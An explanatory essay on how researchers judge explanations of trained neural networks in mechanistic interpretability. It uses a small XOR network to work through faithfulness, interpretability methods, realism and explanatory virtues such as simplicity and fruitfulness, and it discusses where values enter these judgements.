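# How Researchers Choose and Judge Explanations of Complex Learned Systems, and the Part Played by Values

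## What it is to explain a learned system, and where judgement enters

A learned system is one whose workings come from learning rather than from a written design. Brains are learned systems, and so are trained neural networks, the programs behind current chatbots and image recognisers. The people who build a neural network specify how it should learn, but not how the finished network does its job, which they usually do not know. Researchers therefore study it much as biologists study an animal. One branch of this work, mechanistic interpretability, explains a network by the internal parts and steps that cause its behaviour. People disagree about what makes such an explanation adequate (good enough for its purpose), who sets the standard, and how to find out that an explanation is false.

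The disagreement is easier to follow in a small network, such as one that receives two bits, each 0 or 1, and answers yes if they differ. This function is XOR, short for "exclusive or", and two internal units are enough to compute it. The "sum" unit adds the two bits. The "both" unit adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0, so it is active only when both bits are 1. The output is the "sum" unit's value minus twice the "both" unit's value, and the network answers yes when the output is above one half.

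| Input bits | Sum unit | Both unit | Output | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

Give the network a 1 and a 0, and it answers yes. Why?

One correct answer is about training. The network began with random weights (the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on the next), and an optimisation procedure adjusted them slightly, over many passes through the four cases, until the errors went away. Another answer is about the task. The network is meant to output a yes when the two bits differ, and here they do. Someone who wants the algorithm can be told that the network counts the ones and cancels the count if it reaches two. An engineer may prefer an answer about the parts, which is that the sum unit was at 1 and the "both" unit was at 0, so the output was 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. Someone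 who was hoping for a no can be told that changing either bit alone would have produced one.

All of these are true, but none can replace the others. The training history doesn't help the person who wanted a no. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, starts from the idea that an explanation answers a why-question, then sorts explanations by which part of machine learning needs explaining and which part does the explaining. The parts are the system in the world, the data, the function from inputs to outputs, the model that computes this function, and the optimisation procedure. People affected by an automated decision may well want the model used to explain their own result, even if they don't want the model itself explained. Confusing the two is common, and it leads some to conclude that the model's inner workings are irrelevant to the people affected.

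Räz also shows how a contrast narrows a question. "Why did I get a 0?" is open to almost any answer. "Why a 0 and not a 1?" directs attention to what separates the two results, and "which inputs close to mine would have got a 1?" narrows the question further, to cases near one input. Some writers think that every explanation involves such a contrast. Räz disagrees, and the table above seems to support him, since it answers the open question for every input without a contrast. Other people want to know who designed and tested the system and who governs it. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, classes those questions under transparency, separately from questions about how the system works.

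### Levels and kinds of explanation

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr proposed studying information-processing machines at three levels. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies his scheme to neural networks. The computational level concerns the goal and why it suits the situation, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and the procedure, and the implementation level concerns the physical system that carries the procedure out. A barn owl finds a mouse in the dark by working out the direction of a sound (computational). Its brain compares when the sound reaches each ear (algorithmic), using nerve fibres that delay the signals and cells that respond most when two signals arrive together (implementation). For the XOR network, the computational level is reporting whether the bits differ, the algorithmic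 level is counting the ones and cancelling a count of two, and the implementation level is the multiplications and additions as some chip performs them. The training story falls outside Marr's levels because it concerns how the system came to be, not how it works now.

The levels can come apart. A different network could produce the same table with a left-only unit, active when the left bit alone is 1, a right-only unit for the opposite case, and an output that adds them. At the computational level nothing distinguishes this network from the one that counts. At the algorithmic level they differ. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a pair of terms for what follows. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the system, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps also match the system's internal steps. "It checks for left-only and right-only" is behaviourally faithful to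 the counting network and explanatorily unfaithful to it. (Researchers have trained real XOR networks to see how many rival accounts survive the usual tests.)

Explanations also differ in kind. Some appeal to a law, a regularity that covers the case, without describing what happens inside the system. For example, people notice an added weight only if it exceeds a roughly constant fraction of what they already hold, which explains why a coin is obvious in an empty hand but imperceptible in a full shopping bag. Similarly, researchers can explain why a language model trained with more computation predicts text better by citing a scaling law, a smooth curve along which prediction error falls as computation grows.

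An explanation by cause and mechanism follows the chain from cause to effect without gaps. For example, a nerve cell fires because channels in its membrane open, sodium flows in, and the change in voltage opens more channels. For neural networks, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of induction heads, two cooperating components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in its text. One component marks each word with the word before it. The other finds an earlier place where the current word occurred and copies whatever followed it there.

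A functional explanation explains a part by what it is for. Owls have those delaying fibres because the fibres help them hunt in the dark. In an example that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from earlier work on image classifiers, a network has units that respond to car windows because windows help it recognise cars. A functional explanation can be correct even when the mechanism is unknown.

The list is not complete, and not every explanation cites a cause, as Räz points out. One example is the explanation of why all XOR networks of this design need internal units. Suppose a network had none, so that its output was w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and it answered yes when this was positive. The two cases that should give yes require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The two that should give no require b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No numbers satisfy both.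 This explains why training a network without internal units always fails, and it does not mention any event inside the network.

### Why the weights are not yet an explanation

Much of the difficulty in explaining a brain comes from limited access to its inner workings. Researchers who have a neural network's files, by contrast, can read every weight, repeat any run exactly and change any internal value. Yet Beisbart and Räz (2022) observe in *Philosophy of science at sea* that scientists who know every parameter still do not understand the network, because so many units interact that nobody can easily match their activity to features that people recognise in the data.

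Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the extreme case of this. For any network and any input, there is a record of every operation in the computation, in order. The record amounts to a formal proof that this input leads to this output. They count it as an explanation, though typically a poor one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

For XOR, the record is only a few lines, hardly longer than the algorithm, so the problem is hard to see. It is easier to see with a network that receives twenty bits and reports whether the number of ones is odd, a task of which XOR is the two-bit case. The table of inputs and answers now has 1,048,576 rows, but a reader can rebuild all of it from the single line "it answers yes when the number of ones is odd". This is compression, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, tie closely to understanding. A description that leaves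 nothing out compresses nothing, so it gives the reader the original problem in another format.

Compression is not sufficient for explanation, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but harder to understand. Compression may also not always be possible. Data without regularities has no shorter description, and there might be no better description of a network that has memorised random labels than a table of the inputs and their labels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in networks that have learned something general, but they give no argument for this.

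Some philosophers would object that the complete record is already an explanation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, whose position Beisbart and Räz discuss, regard a network as a web of causes, so that its outputs already have causal explanations. On their account, researchers lack an interpretation, which relates an explanation that is hard to understand to one that people can follow. Beisbart and Räz find this distinction rather stipulative, because engineers who work on interpretability do not seem to have an explanation that they merely want to simplify. Whether the complete record counts as an explanation matters little here, because on either account someone has to decide which details to leave out before anyone can understand the network.

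### The instruments

Several methods help with that decision, and the XOR network is a convenient place to show how they work.

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. For an image classifier, the result is often a heat map over the picture. On the input 1, 0, a method that flips one bit at a time gives both bits the same score. These scores show which inputs matter but not what the network does with them. Barez and colleagues also warn that different attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction.

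A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's internal activity. A probe trained on the two internal units to report whether both bits are 1 would succeed. This would show that the units contain the information, but not whether the rest of the network uses it.

To find that out, researchers intervene by changing an internal value and observing the effect. Ablation removes a part, usually by setting its activity to zero or to its average. With the both unit set to zero, the XOR network gives the wrong answer, yes, for 1, 1 and the right answer for the other three inputs. Patching replaces a value with the value from another input. If the network runs on 1, 0 but the both unit is given the value it has for 1, 1, the output drops from 1 to −1 and the answer changes to no.

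A circuit is a set of units and connections in a network that researchers believe is responsible for one behaviour. In a language model, they hope it is a small part of the network. One automated search works backwards from the output, patches each connection in turn, and deletes it if a chosen score changes by less than a chosen threshold.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents another network's internal activity as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers turned to it because single units in large networks often respond to several unrelated things. Training balances accurate reconstruction against keeping the number of active features small, and the researcher usually sets that balance in advance. Neuroscientists used the same idea in the 1990s to break natural images into sparse components, which resembled the patterns that cells in the primary visual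 cortex respond to.

All of these methods need settings. Patching, for example, needs a replacement value and a score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already accepted a theory, namely that features are rarely active and combine by simple addition, even though the method may seem to rely on the data alone.

### Values and choices

Someone has to choose those settings, and their reasons can reflect epistemic or non-epistemic values. An epistemic value is a feature, such as accuracy or scope, that people prize because they think it serves truth or understanding. A non-epistemic value is a moral, social or practical aim, such as avoiding harm or saving money. One explanation can serve both kinds of value. Mittelstadt distinguishes understanding as a good in itself, for science and for human curiosity, from the practical goods that explanations of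 AI support, including accountability, legal rights, debugging and detecting bias.

Among epistemic values, an explanatory virtue is a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true, if any such properties exist, while an explanatory preference is a property that people prize, whether or not it indicates truth. Many people prefer simple explanations, but evidence would have to show whether simplicity is also a virtue, particularly for explanations of learned systems. A reader who finds "it counts the ones" neater than "it checks for left-only and right-only" has expressed a preference, and the network's internal units may or may not count the ones.

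Any study that explains a learned system involves at least these choices:

- The question, which includes the range of inputs that the answer should cover.
- The level. "It reports whether the bits differ" and a list of multiplications are about the same network.
- The admissible form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the name "mechanistic interpretability" for causal, step-by-step explanations of the network itself that refer to real entities and that evidence could refute. They add that other kinds may be just as useful.
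- The measure of fit. Suppose someone explains the XOR network by "it answers yes when at least one bit is 1". Counted by rows of the table, this is right three times in four. In an invented setting where two ones turn up once in a hundred runs, it is right 99 times in a hundred. A measure that compares internal steps would reject it in both settings, because nothing in the explanation corresponds to the both unit.
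- The threshold for acceptance. A match of 99 per cent might do for rough monitoring and be far too low for a guarantee of safety.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude from choices like the last two that explanations of networks are value-laden. They quote researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one only ever interprets a network at a given scale of precision, and add that one also needs a metric that defines precision. They therefore think the value-free ideal, the principle that non-epistemic values should not influence how scientists assess evidence, is probably unattainable and undesirable.

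The argument conflates two claims, one stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that a researcher's goals affect which question to ask and how precise the answer needs to be. This is hard to deny, and a defender of the value-free ideal can accept it. Once the question and the required precision are fixed, it might still be a matter of fact whether an explanation answers the question precisely enough. The stronger, contested claim is that moral and social aims also affect when the evidence is sufficient. This claim needs separate support, such as the argument from inductive risk, which appeals to the harm that a mistaken verdict can do.

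There are several competing views on how to make these choices. Realists hold that a trained network has one true mechanism and that an explanation is adequate as far as it matches that mechanism. Those who put prediction first judge an explanation by how well it forecasts what the system will do in new conditions. Pragmatists regard an explanation as a tool, adequate if it serves the purpose someone wanted it for. Defenders of the value-free ideal accept that researchers may use moral and social aims to choose a question, but not to assess the evidence. Their opponents hold that researchers may also legitimately consider these aims when deciding how much evidence is enough.

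## The realist view that a network has one true mechanism

Realists hold that there is a fact about how a trained network produces its outputs, and that anyone who explains the network gets that fact right or wrong. In *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984), the philosopher Wesley Salmon defended what he called the ontic conception of explanation ("ontic" means concerned with what exists). He held that explaining an event means showing how it fits into the pattern of causes that produced it. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, went further and identified the explanation with the causes themselves. On his account, the explanation of a power cut is the tree that fell on the cable. An engineer's report can describe that explanation well or badly, but the tree caused the power cut whether or not anyone wrote a report.

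On this account, an explanation can be convincing but wrong. Every engineer in the region might accept a report that wrongly blames a faulty transformer. Many things happen whenever a network runs, so a realist also needs a way to tell which ones belong to the mechanism. Craver's test, roughly, is that a part belongs if changing the part changes the behaviour and setting off the behaviour changes the part. The "both" unit in the XOR network passes, because silencing it produces a wrong answer for 1, 1, and giving the network 1, 1 activates it. The chip's temperature fails, because although running the network warms the chip, warming the chip by a degree does not change any answer.

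In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), David Kaplan and Craver turned this idea into a requirement for models. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to the parts, activities or organisation of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts. A model may simplify, but if it only reproduces the system's behaviour, they regard it as a description and not an explanation.

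Two equations for XOR show the difference. For binary inputs, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ and (x₁ − x₂)² both give 0, 1, 1, 0, so no test of outputs can distinguish them. In the counting network, x₁ + x₂ is the value of the sum unit, x₁x₂ always equals the value of the both unit, and −2 is the weight from the both unit to the output. Nothing in that network takes a difference or squares one, so by Kaplan and Craver's requirement, only the first equation explains it. Only the second would explain a network with a unit that subtracted one input from the other and squared the result.

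### Mechanisms inside artificial networks

Kaplan and Craver were writing about brains. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study complex AI systems in the same way, as biologists study organisms. They contrast this with the usual practice in explainable AI, which they call divide and conquer. Developers build a separate method for each kind of question, such as which features of an input mattered or what change would have reversed a decision. Kästner and Crook accept that these methods often serve their users well. But they object that the answers, even taken together, don't explain how the whole system works, and that people need such an explanation to anticipate its behaviour on inputs nobody has tried.

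One of their examples is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests gave no reason to expect this. A heat map highlighting the label would show that it mattered, but not why CLIP relied on it. In 2021, Goh and colleagues studied the inside of the model and found units that respond both to images and to written text. Once researchers know about those units, they can explain the mistake and predict others like it.

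Their most detailed example is a set of curve detectors that Chris Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1, an image classifier. For each unit in the early layers, Olah's team synthesised an image that activated the unit as strongly as possible. They sorted the units into families by what the images contained, such as colour contrasts, lines or curves, and then traced the connections from the curve units back to the input. In the team's short account, units that respond to small striped patches feed units for rough lines, which feed units for lines and early curves, which feed the curve detectors. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters.

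Synthesised images can mislead, so the team also checked how the units responded to natural photographs. The photographs did not settle whether the units detected curves in general or only a fixed set of curved objects. Synthetic curves activated the units whatever the colour or fill, which is evidence against a fixed set of objects. One researcher then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following the team's account, and it responded to the same stimuli very similarly to the original.

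The hand-built circuit is good evidence that the account leaves out little that is important, since a missing step would probably have produced a poor copy. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 itself works this way, because the team compared responses, and networks that work differently can respond alike, as the two XOR networks do. The connections that the team traced in the original network are stronger evidence for the claim about its mechanism.

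Scale is an obvious worry, since GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, 3.5 million times as many as the curve circuit. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers look for patterns rather than the role of each parameter, that patterns recur within a network, and that a fairly abstract description is often enough. They also think AI researchers are better placed than neuroscientists, because they know every weight and can intervene however they like. These are reasons to try the approach, and the curve circuit shows that it can work for an early stage of vision, but it doesn't show that later stages, or language models, have equally tidy parts.

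Kästner and Crook only partly follow the ontic account. They define a system as opaque to a person who doesn't know the elements relevant to their goals, so a developer and a user may find the same network opaque in different ways. A realist can accept this, because people's interests determine which patterns are worth looking for, but whether those patterns exist depends on the network.

### The explanation that a network already contains

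Ayonrinde and Jaburi take realism further. They hold that a network which has learned something general already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. To succeed on new cases, the network must have exploited regularities in its training data, and the internal structures that exploit them amount to a compressed account of those regularities. They call the ideal explanation in terms of these structures the ur-explanation, after the German prefix for "original". It need not be interesting, since a network may have memorised some answers or may rely on a set of faulty rules of thumb.

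Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument adapts the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for realism about science. Putnam argued that scientific theories predict new observations so well that it would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that trained networks also make accurate predictions about new cases, so their internal representations probably correspond to something real. They then apply the same reasoning to explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts the activity at every layer, and interventions on that activity have the expected effects, it would be a great coincidence if the explanation did not match the mechanism.

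How much of a coincidence it is when an unfaithful explanation passes a test depends on how many such explanations researchers try and how easily they pass. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 10,000 candidate explanations are faithful. If all of these pass a test and 5 per cent of the unfaithful ones do too, then 100 faithful and 495 unfaithful explanations pass, and an explanation that passes has only a 17 per cent chance of being faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi know of this base-rate problem and rely on Dawid and Hartmann's version of Putnam's argument, which avoids it. They also concede that current tests may give much too weak evidence for the conclusion.

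They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but the argument supports this much less. Even if success shows that an explanation is approximately true, another explanation in different terms might be equally successful. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

### Four conditions and a definition of faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as valid in mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

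- **Model-level.** It concerns the network and not the larger system around it. A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. The procedure that picks a piece, the tools and the prompts all belong to the system, so an explanation that reads off the reasoning a chatbot writes down is not model-level.
- **Ontic.** It refers to real entities in the network. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" gives a chain of causes, but there is no aether.
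- **Causal-mechanistic.** It follows a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" mentions real things but gives no steps.
- **Falsifiable.** It yields predictions that could turn out wrong. "The seasons change when Zeus feels like it" is compatible with any weather.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge a drawback of the model-level condition. People mostly deal with systems rather than individual models. If several models work together, or one model uses outside tools, an accurate explanation of each network may not explain the behaviour of the whole system.

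The ontic condition raises a harder question, since nobody can point at a feature as they can at a bottle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists must posit to explain what they see. As a partial test, they use the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three criteria for when a pattern of activity represents a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the activity misrepresent the property. The probe, ablation and patching in the previous section show that the "both" unit in the XOR network meets all three criteria for the property "both bits are 1".

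Explanatory faithfulness is the match between the steps of an explanation and the internal steps of a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it for a network M, a range of inputs D and an explanation E that specifies an algorithm. At each layer i, the algorithm gives intermediate values sᵢ and the network has activations xᵢ. E is explanatorily faithful to M over D to the extent that sᵢ closely matches xᵢ at every layer, for inputs in D.

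The rival account of the XOR network, that it checks for left-only and right-only, gets every output right. Its intermediate values tell a different story:

| Input bits | Sum unit, both unit | Left-only, right-only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The rival account's values differ from the network's on two of the four inputs. An explanation need not use the network's own units, but no translation could recover the network's activity from the rival's values, because the rival gives 0, 0 and 1, 1 the same value while the network gives them different ones.

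The definition leaves open how to measure distance, what cut-off counts as "closely", and which range of inputs to consider. If the input 1, 1 never occurs, the both unit is always at 0, and "it adds the two bits" is perfectly faithful to the network over the remaining inputs.

A larger difficulty is that an exact copy of the network satisfies the definition as well as any explanation can. If E is an exact copy of M, then sᵢ equals xᵢ at every layer and on every input. But the copy, like a complete record of the network's operations, compresses nothing. Realists therefore have to add a requirement for compression, because correspondence with the mechanism does not determine how much an explanation should leave out.

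### How virtues rank valid explanations

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes choosing between valid explanations by their explanatory virtues. Two research teams had published incompatible explanations of what appeared to be the same network, which gave Ayonrinde and Jaburi a practical reason to look for a method. They start from five criteria by which scientists judge theories, named by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn in his essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. They combine these with criteria from other traditions and define most of them mathematically.

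Part of the mathematics comes from Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*. Their starting point is Bayes' rule, which states how probable an explanation E is once the data x are known. In logarithms the parts of the rule add up:

log P(E | x) = log P(x | E) + log P(E) − log P(x)

The last term is the same for every explanation, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. P(E) is the prior, the probability of the explanation before seeing the data. Wojtowicz and DeDeo divide log P(x | E), which measures fit, into how well the explanation predicts each observation alone and how well it predicts how the observations go together. They argue that the qualities people look for in explanations are the separate terms of this sum. Simplicity affects the sum through the prior.

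Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definitions follow the same division. Write x for the data available when someone devises the explanation.

- **Accuracy** is P(x | E), the probability of all the data together if the explanation is true.
- **Descriptiveness** is Σ log P(xᵢ | E), the sum of the log-probabilities of the single observations, each taken alone.
- **Co-explanation** is the logarithm of accuracy minus descriptiveness. It is high when the explanation links observations to one another.
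- **Fruitfulness** is P(x′ | E), where x′ stands for later data that nobody had when they devised the explanation. Kuhn meant something broader, including the new lines of research that a theory opens.
- **Simplicity** has three versions. Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation. Conciseness, written |E|_B, is the length of its description in bits, for a reader who already knows the background theory B. Kolmogorov complexity, k(E), is the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Lower is better for each.

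Suppose two units in a network each read 0 or 1, and on some input both read 1. One explanation is that the units behave like two independent fair coins, so the probability of two ones is 1/4. Another is that one earlier unit, itself like a fair coin, drives both, so the probability is 1/2. Each reading taken alone has probability 1/2 on either explanation, so descriptiveness is −1 − 1 = −2 bits for both. The explanations differ in co-explanation, which is the log of the joint probability minus descriptiveness. It is log₂(1/4) − (−2) = 0 bits for independent coins and log₂(1/2) − (−2) = 1 bit for the shared cause.

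Now suppose that the readings agree on n inputs in a row. The probability of this is (1/4)ⁿ under independent coins and (1/2)ⁿ under the shared cause, so the shared cause gains n bits. If its description is 5 bits longer, because it mentions an extra unit and two connections, the two explanations are tied after five agreeing pairs and the shared cause leads from the sixth. The shared cause is also riskier, because a single disagreeing pair has probability 0 under it and would refute it, while no sequence of readings can refute independent coins.

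Some of these quantities can be calculated before any data arrive, by averaging over what the explanation predicts. Average co-explanation is called unification, and it is 1 bit for the shared cause and 0 for the independent coins. Average log-probability is called precision, and more precise explanations rule out more outcomes. Precision is −1 bit for the shared cause and −2 bits for the coins.

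The division into terms depends on how one describes the data, as Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out with a medical example. In the coin example, one could record the first reading and whether the second agrees with it, instead of the two readings. Under the shared cause, the first reading has probability 1/2 and agreement has probability 1. Descriptiveness is now −1 bit and co-explanation is 0. The total is still −1 bit, but the explanation no longer gets credit for linking two observations. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers often disagree about the right variables, so the total is safer to rely on than a co-explanation score, which partly reflects the variables they chose.

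Ayonrinde and Jaburi take one further virtue from the physicist David Deutsch, who asks that explanations be hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter visits the underworld. Put another goddess in her place and the predictions stay the same. The tilt of the Earth's axis also explains winter, but nobody can alter the tilt without altering the predictions. Formally, they call an explanation hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

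hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

which means that no small edit gives a better balance of fit and complexity.

This formula captures less than Deutsch's idea. Suppose that k is a length in bits and that an explanation of length k has a prior probability proportional to 2 to the power −k. Then hv(E) is the logarithm of the explanation's probability given the data, apart from a constant, so it combines accuracy and simplicity and adds nothing new. It also does not clearly exclude the myth. Exchanging one goddess for another with an equally short name leaves hv unchanged, and an explanation can be a local maximum even if some of its neighbours score equally well. Requiring every neighbour to score worse would exclude the myth, but it would also exclude the axis tilt, because a harmless change of wording can leave that explanation's score unchanged too.

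Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues. They apply the framework to the complete record of a network's operations. The record meets all four conditions of validity and does well on accuracy, precision and descriptiveness. But they fault it for lacking compression, treating each input separately and predicting nothing new. They also find it easy to vary, since a small change to one weight typically doesn't affect the network's performance.

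### How four methods score

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then rate four methods, including sparse autoencoders and circuits, which appeared in the previous section. The other two are clustering and compact proofs. Clustering groups similar inputs or activations and represents each group by a typical member. Compact proofs turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about how well the network performs.

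| Method | Strengths, in their judgement | Weaknesses, in their judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clustering | Falsifiable; compresses, with adjustable simplicity | Gives no causal steps; usually inaccurate for complex networks |
| Sparse autoencoders | Accurate, falsifiable, tested on new data; one dictionary serves many activations | May be ad hoc and easy to vary |
| Circuits | Falsifiable; accurate under interventions | Little unification or co-explanation; few general laws |
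| Compact proofs | Reward accuracy, simplicity and precision; generally need a causal explanation to give a useful guarantee | Nobody yet knows how to scale them to much larger networks |

Braun and colleagues found that some features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary may have little effect on what the network does afterwards. Researchers can adjust such features freely without making the explanation worse, and they can enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason. Circuits have a different fault, because researchers usually find a separate circuit for each task and give no credit for reusing parts, even though some parts, such as the induction heads described earlier, serve many tasks.

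These scores are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own judgements. They supply a rubric with three grades for each virtue so that others can repeat the scoring, but the grades depend on words like "partially" and "strongly", which two readers could apply differently. Jaburi has co-written work on compact proofs, the method they find most promising, and Ayonrinde has co-written a version of sparse autoencoders that they assess favourably. These ties don't make the ratings wrong, but they make independent ratings more desirable. The ratings also concern only whether a method takes account of a virtue, and a method that rewards simplicity can still produce a false explanation.

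Their complaint about general laws applies to nearly the whole field. They compare a researcher who catalogues a network's features to a biologist who names beetles without asking how they evolved. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are confident that laws exist and point to several regularities, such as scaling laws. But most of the laws they have in mind describe training and broad averages. They expect such a theory to relate to mechanistic interpretability as physics relates to biology. A law of that kind could help explain one circuit, as the laws of diffusion help explain a nerve cell, without identifying which circuit a given network contains.

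### Two measures of simplicity, two explanations

The three versions of simplicity can disagree, as sparse autoencoders show. The usual method measures simplicity by sparsity, the number of features active at once, which is a kind of parsimony because it counts entities. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes measuring description length instead, the number of bits needed to convey the explanation.

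In another invented case, a network's activity records an object with one of ten colours and one of ten shapes. One dictionary might have a feature for each colour and each shape, 20 in all, with two active for any object. Another might have a feature for each combination, such as "red square", 100 in all, with one active. If both reconstruct the activity perfectly, the dictionary of combinations scores better on sparsity because it uses one active feature per object instead of two.

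Minimising description length gives the opposite result. Identifying the object takes log₂ 100 bits with the combinations and log₂ 10 + log₂ 10 bits with separate colours and shapes, both about 6.6 bits. But the description must also include the dictionary, and the dictionary of combinations has five times as many entries. If each entry takes the same number of bits, separate colours and shapes give the shorter total description. A researcher will therefore report that the network has a feature for red squares if they minimise the number of active features, but a feature for red if they minimise the total number of bits.

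According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, changing from sparsity to description length prevented unwanted splitting of general features into narrow ones, gave researchers a reason to choose one dictionary size over another, and made the explanation unique. Uniqueness here means that one explanation scores best on the chosen measure. It doesn't show whether the network itself uses redness separately from squareness. A realist would settle that by intervention, for example by changing the activity that seems to represent red and checking whether later layers respond in the same way for every shape. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that researchers don't yet know how to ensure that these features are the ones that matter to the network's later behaviour.

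### Do the virtues point to truth?

Kuhn thought that his five criteria for choosing theories work as values, which influence a choice without dictating it. Scientists who share the criteria can apply them differently, because each is imprecise, and the criteria can conflict. Copernicus's system, for example, was no more accurate than Ptolemy's, and it clashed with the physics of its day. Whether it was simpler depended on what one counted, since calculations took about as much labour in both systems, but Copernicus needed fewer circles to account for the rough motions of the planets. Kuhn didn't regard this leeway as a defect, because a field in which everyone judged alike might abandon new ideas too early or adopt them too soon.

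A realist can reply that formulas remove some of the imprecision and that evidence gradually removes the conflict. Suppose, in the example of the two units, that one researcher penalizes the shared cause by 5 bits for its extra complexity and another penalizes it by 20. After ten agreeing pairs, only the first researcher prefers the shared cause. After 21, both do, because the penalties stay fixed while each pair adds one bit of evidence. Researchers studying a network can gather that evidence in an afternoon, whereas sixteenth-century astronomers could not gather theirs so quickly.

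The reply works only if the explanations assign different probabilities to something researchers can observe. If they make the same predictions about every output, activation and intervention, no amount of data will change their relative probabilities, and the choice depends on the prior and the measure of simplicity behind it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also allow researchers to weigh the virtues differently depending on what they want the explanation for. This is reasonable advice for choosing a tool, but it fits less well with their claim that the virtues are signs of truth, because a researcher's plans don't affect what mechanism the network has.

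Bas van Fraassen objected to that claim in *The Scientific Image* (1980), arguing that simplicity is a pragmatic merit. A simple theory is easier to use, which is a good reason to work with it but no reason to believe it, since nobody has shown that the world is more likely to be simple than complicated. Wojtowicz and DeDeo list benefits of simplicity that fit his view well. Simple explanations are easier to remember, teach and apply without mistakes. They also observe that precision can be a vice. Before the evidence comes in, an explanation that rules out more is easier to get wrong, so someone who is uncertain may sensibly prefer one that commits them to less.

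Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't answer van Fraassen at length. They hope readers will agree that their explanatory virtues indicate truth, and refer to a book by the philosopher Samuel Schindler for the arguments. Realists have several replies, including one from probability. There are 2ᵏ possible descriptions of k bits, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so their average probability is at most 1 in 2ᵏ. Long explanations must therefore be improbable on average. But a particular long explanation may still be more probable than a particular short one, and an explanation's length depends on the language it is written in.

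A better-known reply is that complex explanations can overfit. An explanation with enough exceptions and adjustable parts can fit any data, including its chance features, and will then do badly on new cases. Statisticians penalise extra parameters for this reason. This shows that simplicity can help with prediction, but van Fraassen could accept that without believing that the simpler explanation is true.

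Realists have a more promising argument about learned systems. If training tends to produce simple mechanisms, a simple explanation is more likely to be true of a trained network, even if the universe is not simple. Whether training does this is an empirical question, and Simon and colleagues include shared inductive biases, networks' tendencies to learn some solutions rather than others, among the regularities that a theory of deep learning should cover. But the argument also requires that the mechanisms training favors be simple by the measure researchers use to judge explanations, and a mechanism that training reaches easily may take pages to describe in English.

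In essays from the 1990s, Helen Longino, a philosopher who studies the social side of science, challenged Kuhn's list of criteria by comparing it with another, which she drew from the work of feminist scientists: empirical adequacy (fit with the evidence), novelty, ontological heterogeneity (room for many different kinds of thing), complexity of interaction, applicability to human needs, and diffusion of power. Only the first is clearly on both lists. Longino argued that neither list has the better claim to be purely epistemic. For instance, scientists who insist on Kuhn's seemingly neutral criterion of consistency with accepted theories will preserve any prejudice those theories contain.

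Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework, in which consistency means only that an explanation doesn't contradict itself. But accepted theory still plays a role, because they define an explanation's prior probability relative to a background theory. A realist will also say that applicability to human needs and diffusion of power are good reasons to pursue one line of research over another, but have no bearing on whether an explanation is correct.

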